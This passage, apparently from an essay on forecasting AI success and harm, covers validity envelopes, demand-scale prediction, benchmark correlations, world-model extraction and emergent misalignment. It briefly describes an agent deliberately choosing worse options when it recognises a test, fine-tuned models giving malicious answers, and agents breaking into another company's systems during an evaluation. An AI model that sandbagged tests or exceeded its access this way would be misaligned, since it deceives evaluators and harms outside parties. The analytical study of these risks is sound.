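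Burden and Hernández-Orallo's reassurance is only about predicting success, and it depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get harder. Covering a wider range of tasks weakens it, because each kind of task may have its own limit.

### Validity envelopes

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that a system that often fails can still be safe to use if people can foresee where it will fail. The paper separates a system's task, such as driving a car, from the task of predicting how well the drive will go. A separate predictor can do the second task by forecasting a "validity indicator", such as success, safety, fairness or energy use, without having to forecast every turn of the wheel.

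The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that each average a score of 62.5% on roads that vary in how foggy and how winding they are. One car's results depend on the bends and another's on the fog, so each can be predicted from a single feature. Predicting the next two requires both features, and the last two follow no simple pattern. A passenger could use the first car safely by avoiding mountain roads, but would have no easy way to tell which trips were safe in either of the last two.

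Unpredictability is the error that remains after somebody has built the best predictor they can afford. With a common scoring rule, it is

*Q* = min E[(*p̂* − *v*)²]

Here *v* is 1 if the job goes well and 0 if it doesn't, *p̂* is the predicted probability that it will go well, and E is the average over situations. The minimum is over all feasible predictors, so a car that seems erratic may become predictable once someone notices that it fails only when the sun is low. But if a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, no predictor can get its error below 0.21.

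The validity envelope is the largest set of situations *W* in which the system does well enough and the predictor is accurate enough:

average of *v* over *W* ≥ ω, and average of (*p̂* − *v*)² over *W* ≤ σ

The table applies this to systems A, B and C from the earlier comparison. Tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10, and the required success rate ω is 85%. The predictor is given each system's curve and each task's difficulty.

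| System | Prediction error | Envelope if σ is 0.1 | Envelope if σ is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (steepest) | 0 | difficulty 0 to 5.9 | difficulty 0 to 5.9 |
| C | 0.09 | difficulty 0 to 5.3 | none |
| B (shallowest) | 0.25 | none | none |

A steep curve gives a larger envelope, as the 2020 argument would suggest. But A's envelope extends to 5.9, even though A fails everything above 5. The definition sets a minimum only for the average, so the largest set that meets it includes tasks that A is certain to fail. A bank using this definition could send customers' requests to an assistant even when it knew the assistant would get them wrong. The bank should set the minimum for each kind of request and each level of difficulty, because an average can hide these failures, just as a pooled failure rate can hide a dangerous kind of task.

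### Demand scales

A single difficulty score often predicts language models' failures poorly, partly because a question can be hard in several ways. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Burden and Hernández-Orallo, instead rate each question on 18 scales. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a rubric that describes each level and gives three sample questions. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for working with numbers.

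The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good. Because the ratings come from the rubrics and not from how often models fail, adding an unusual model to the study does not change them.

Fifteen models then answered the questions, which gave each model a success curve on every scale. The curves were steep for attention and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, but flatter for knowledge of social science. By this measure, a model can therefore be general on one scale and much less general on another. The exact slopes deserve some caution because the fitting method gives half its weight to an artificial point where success is zero.

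For each language model, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict success on a single question. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They scored this predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. On this measure, called AUROC, random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

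| Questions | Score using demand ratings | Score using a fine-tuned language model | Good answers lost in catching 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 45% |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 52% |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 63% |

The last column shows what the scores for demand ratings mean in practice, assuming that the predictions for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. To stop nine in ten of its assistant's failures on unfamiliar work, the bank would also have to turn away nearly two thirds of the requests that the assistant would have handled correctly. This is much better than guessing, which would turn away 90% of them, but it still excludes most of the work the assistant could do correctly.

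Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to restate GPT-4o's score of 0.88, which isn't an accuracy and was for familiar tasks. GPT-4o's score on new benchmarks was 0.83.

The score for OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that reasons before it answers, fell further, from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute drops like this mainly to their question set, which had few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. If they are right, a better question set would restore the score. The result is still evidence against assuming that a more capable model will be easier to predict on unfamiliar work.

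The method does better on groups of questions. On new benchmarks, its predicted success rates differed from the real ones by about four percentage points on average. A bank could use such predictions to estimate how many of next month's requests will fail, even if it could not identify all of them. However, the scales measure what a task demands. Zhou and colleagues leave it to others to add scales for propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, so the predictions are about success and give little information about harm.

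### Common factors in benchmark scores

It takes less work to predict success from the results of other tests. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on another, a score on the first is evidence about the second. The strength of that evidence depends on the correlation *r* between them. If a model scores *z* standard deviations above average on the first test, the best simple guess is that it will score *r* × *z* standard deviations above average on the second, and the uncertainty falls to √(1 − *r*²) times what it was. A correlation of 0.9 removes 56% of the uncertainty, while a correlation of 0.5 removes only 13%.

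If results on many tests correlate, one underlying factor may explain much of the pattern, as Spearman proposed for people. If so, testers could run a few benchmarks on a broad system and infer its results on many others. Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for such factors in language models. Zhou and colleagues point out that the factors changed between the two analyses. They argue that such results depend on which models and benchmarks researchers include, and so go out of date quickly.

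The paper's own results also suggest that one number is not enough to predict how a model will perform. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, but training in step-by-step reasoning raised logic and mathematics scores even for quite small models. A small reasoning model could therefore do well on logic puzzles but badly on history questions.

A common factor is also less useful for choosing among the best models. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 across models of all sizes, and the leading models' scores on the first benchmark vary only a third as much as those of all models. Among the leaders, the correlation falls to about 0.57, and knowing one score removes only 18% of the uncertainty about the other. Even a perfect correlation would only help to rank models. It would not show which requests the best model would fail, and that model might still fail one in ten.

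### What people expect

Most users have no demand ratings or correlation tables. They try a few questions and generalise from the answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, the estimate did not change. According to a statistical model of these judgements, people were more likely to change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

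These habits can make a better model perform worse in use. In one of the paper's examples, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but sees the second solve a hard calculus problem and trusts it with all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model is right every time the user relies on it, and the second only two thirds of the time.

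The second model's breadth misleads the user here because its abilities are patchy. If its success rate stayed high up to some level of difficulty, as people judge it, and then fell steeply, solving the hard problem would guarantee that it could solve the easier ones (the task transitivity described earlier).

To see whether real models mislead people in this way, Vafa and colleagues compared people's estimated expectations with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched those expectations best when a wrong answer and a missed opportunity counted equally, but it matched them worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are serious.

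The reversal appears in the data, but it is small. When mistakes are weighted heavily, all eight models score between 0.379 and 0.392, which means that people gave them a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions they went on to get wrong. That chance was nearly as high for the weakest model as for GPT-4. The more solid finding is that people were overconfident about every model. The authors note that expectations may change as people get used to these systems.

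### Predictable wins and unpredictable moves

Success and actions can differ greatly in how predictable they are. In chess, the Elo rating system gives a player's expected score against an opponent rated *D* points lower as

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

An 800-point Elo advantage in chess gives an expected score of 99%, counting a draw as half a win. A weak player can therefore be almost certain of losing to a master without knowing how. If the weak player could foresee each of the master's moves, he could play them himself and be just as strong. Even a spectator who guesses each move correctly 80% of the time has only about a one in 7,500 chance of guessing 40 in a row.

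AI theorists call this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It suggests that as systems become more capable, their success could become easier to predict while their actions become harder to predict. The formula for unpredictability is consistent with the claim about success. If a system succeeds half the time at every difficulty, the best predictor's error is 0.25. If its developers raise the success rate to 99% at every difficulty, the error falls to about 0.01. The curve is equally flat in both cases, so the gain in predictability comes entirely from greater capability.

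The comparison with chess has two weaknesses. First, the weak player knows what the master wants, while an AI system may be pursuing a goal that its operator has misunderstood. Second, every legal chess move is harmless, so only the players need to care how the master wins, whereas the bank cares how its assistant gets a refund. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, someone could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would try hard to do well in their test without foreseeing that they would break into another company's systems.

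An operator can limit what the system can do, as the bank does with its program for confirming payments, so that the system's exact choice of action matters less.

A company can also predict harm without predicting a system's actions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that estimates whether a prompt will lead to unsafe output and rejects the prompt if so. Suppose one request in 10,000 would lead to harm, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless requests. Harm falls to one request in 100,000, though about 111 of every 112 blocked requests are harmless. This would be a good trade for many businesses. But the 90% figure is hard to establish, because testers would need about 300,000 ordinary requests to find 30 harmful ones.

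### Recovering a world model

A supervisor who could predict the results of each action could check a system's plan for harm before the system carried it out. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposals for proving safety need a world model that makes these predictions, and building one is among the hardest parts of the proposals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently general agent already contains such a model, and that others can extract it just by observing the agent's choices.

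A world model here lists how likely each next situation is, given the current situation and action. A general agent must be competent at a varied set of goals, each with up to *n* steps in order, meaning that its chance of success at every such goal is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. This sense of "general" is closer to breadth than to steepness, because it doesn't require success to fall sharply beyond *n* steps.

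The extraction works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, suppose we want to know how often a stiff button opens a door. We ask a robot to press the button ten times and have the door open either at most six times or at least seven times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we vary the cutoff, the point where its choice switches shows roughly how likely the door is to open on each press.

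For an event with true probability *P*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the extracted probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The model therefore improves as the agent gets better at its goals or can pursue longer ones. The table gives the largest possible error for an agent with δ = 0.1.

| True probability | Goals of up to 101 steps | Goals of up to 1,001 steps |
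|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 percentage points | 2.4 points |
| 1% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.01% | 0.15 points | 0.05 points |

The errors in the bottom row are 15 and 5 times as large as the one in 10,000 probability being estimated, so an agent could be excellent at long tasks and still have learned almost nothing about an event that rare. To guarantee an error no larger than the probability, the agent would have to handle goals of about 22,000 steps. Rare events are therefore a problem here as well as in testing, and many of the harms that concern safety engineers are rare.

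The theorem assumes an environment that has a finite number of situations, is fully observable to the agent, and changes according to fixed probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out anything irreversible, such as a death or the loss of the only copy of a file. The grid world in the 2020 paper is also ruled out, because an agent that falls into a pit there cannot climb out. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, as its title indicates.

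Richens and colleagues ran their experiments in an artificial environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A bank would need a far larger model, because just 100 yes-or-no facts about a customer allow more than 10³⁰ situations.

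The method is attractive for safety mainly because it works best on very capable agents, which may understand their surroundings better than their supervisors do. It also doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings. But it relies on the agent trying to achieve the goals it is given. A system that recognised the questions as a test and deliberately chose the worse option would produce a false model. The theorem also shows only that the information is there, not whether the agent uses it to plan or which of the possible actions the agent will prefer.

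Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. Generality may therefore have a benefit that the 2020 paper did not mention. A system that can pursue many long goals is harder to test, but supervisors may be able to extract useful knowledge from it that a simpler system would lack.

### When narrow training changes other behaviour

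A prediction based on a model's past results applies to that version of the model. Developers often fine-tune models, which means giving them extra training on a small set of examples, and this can change their behaviour on unrelated tasks. Emergent misalignment is one example. In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

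The effect is broad but uneven, so a few unrelated questions may not reveal it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied what determines which questions a model will answer badly. They recorded the models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training. From this they could predict, to some extent, how well aligned the answers to each question would be after the training. If the result holds up, developers could predict which questions most need testing.

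Preventing the problem looks harder. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule in one case of narrow training to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but was better aligned elsewhere, and they found no strong example. They also found that the training changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated test questions, which may be why the behaviour spreads.

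Any of the methods for predicting success could miss such a change. A model that has become malicious may still be just as good at logic and geography, so its demand-scale profile and benchmark scores could stay the same. The problem is worse for a general system because the change can affect many more tasks than in a program that does only one job. If the bank fine-tunes its assistant on mortgage letters, it therefore has good reason to repeat all 210 of its checks, not just those that involve mortgages.
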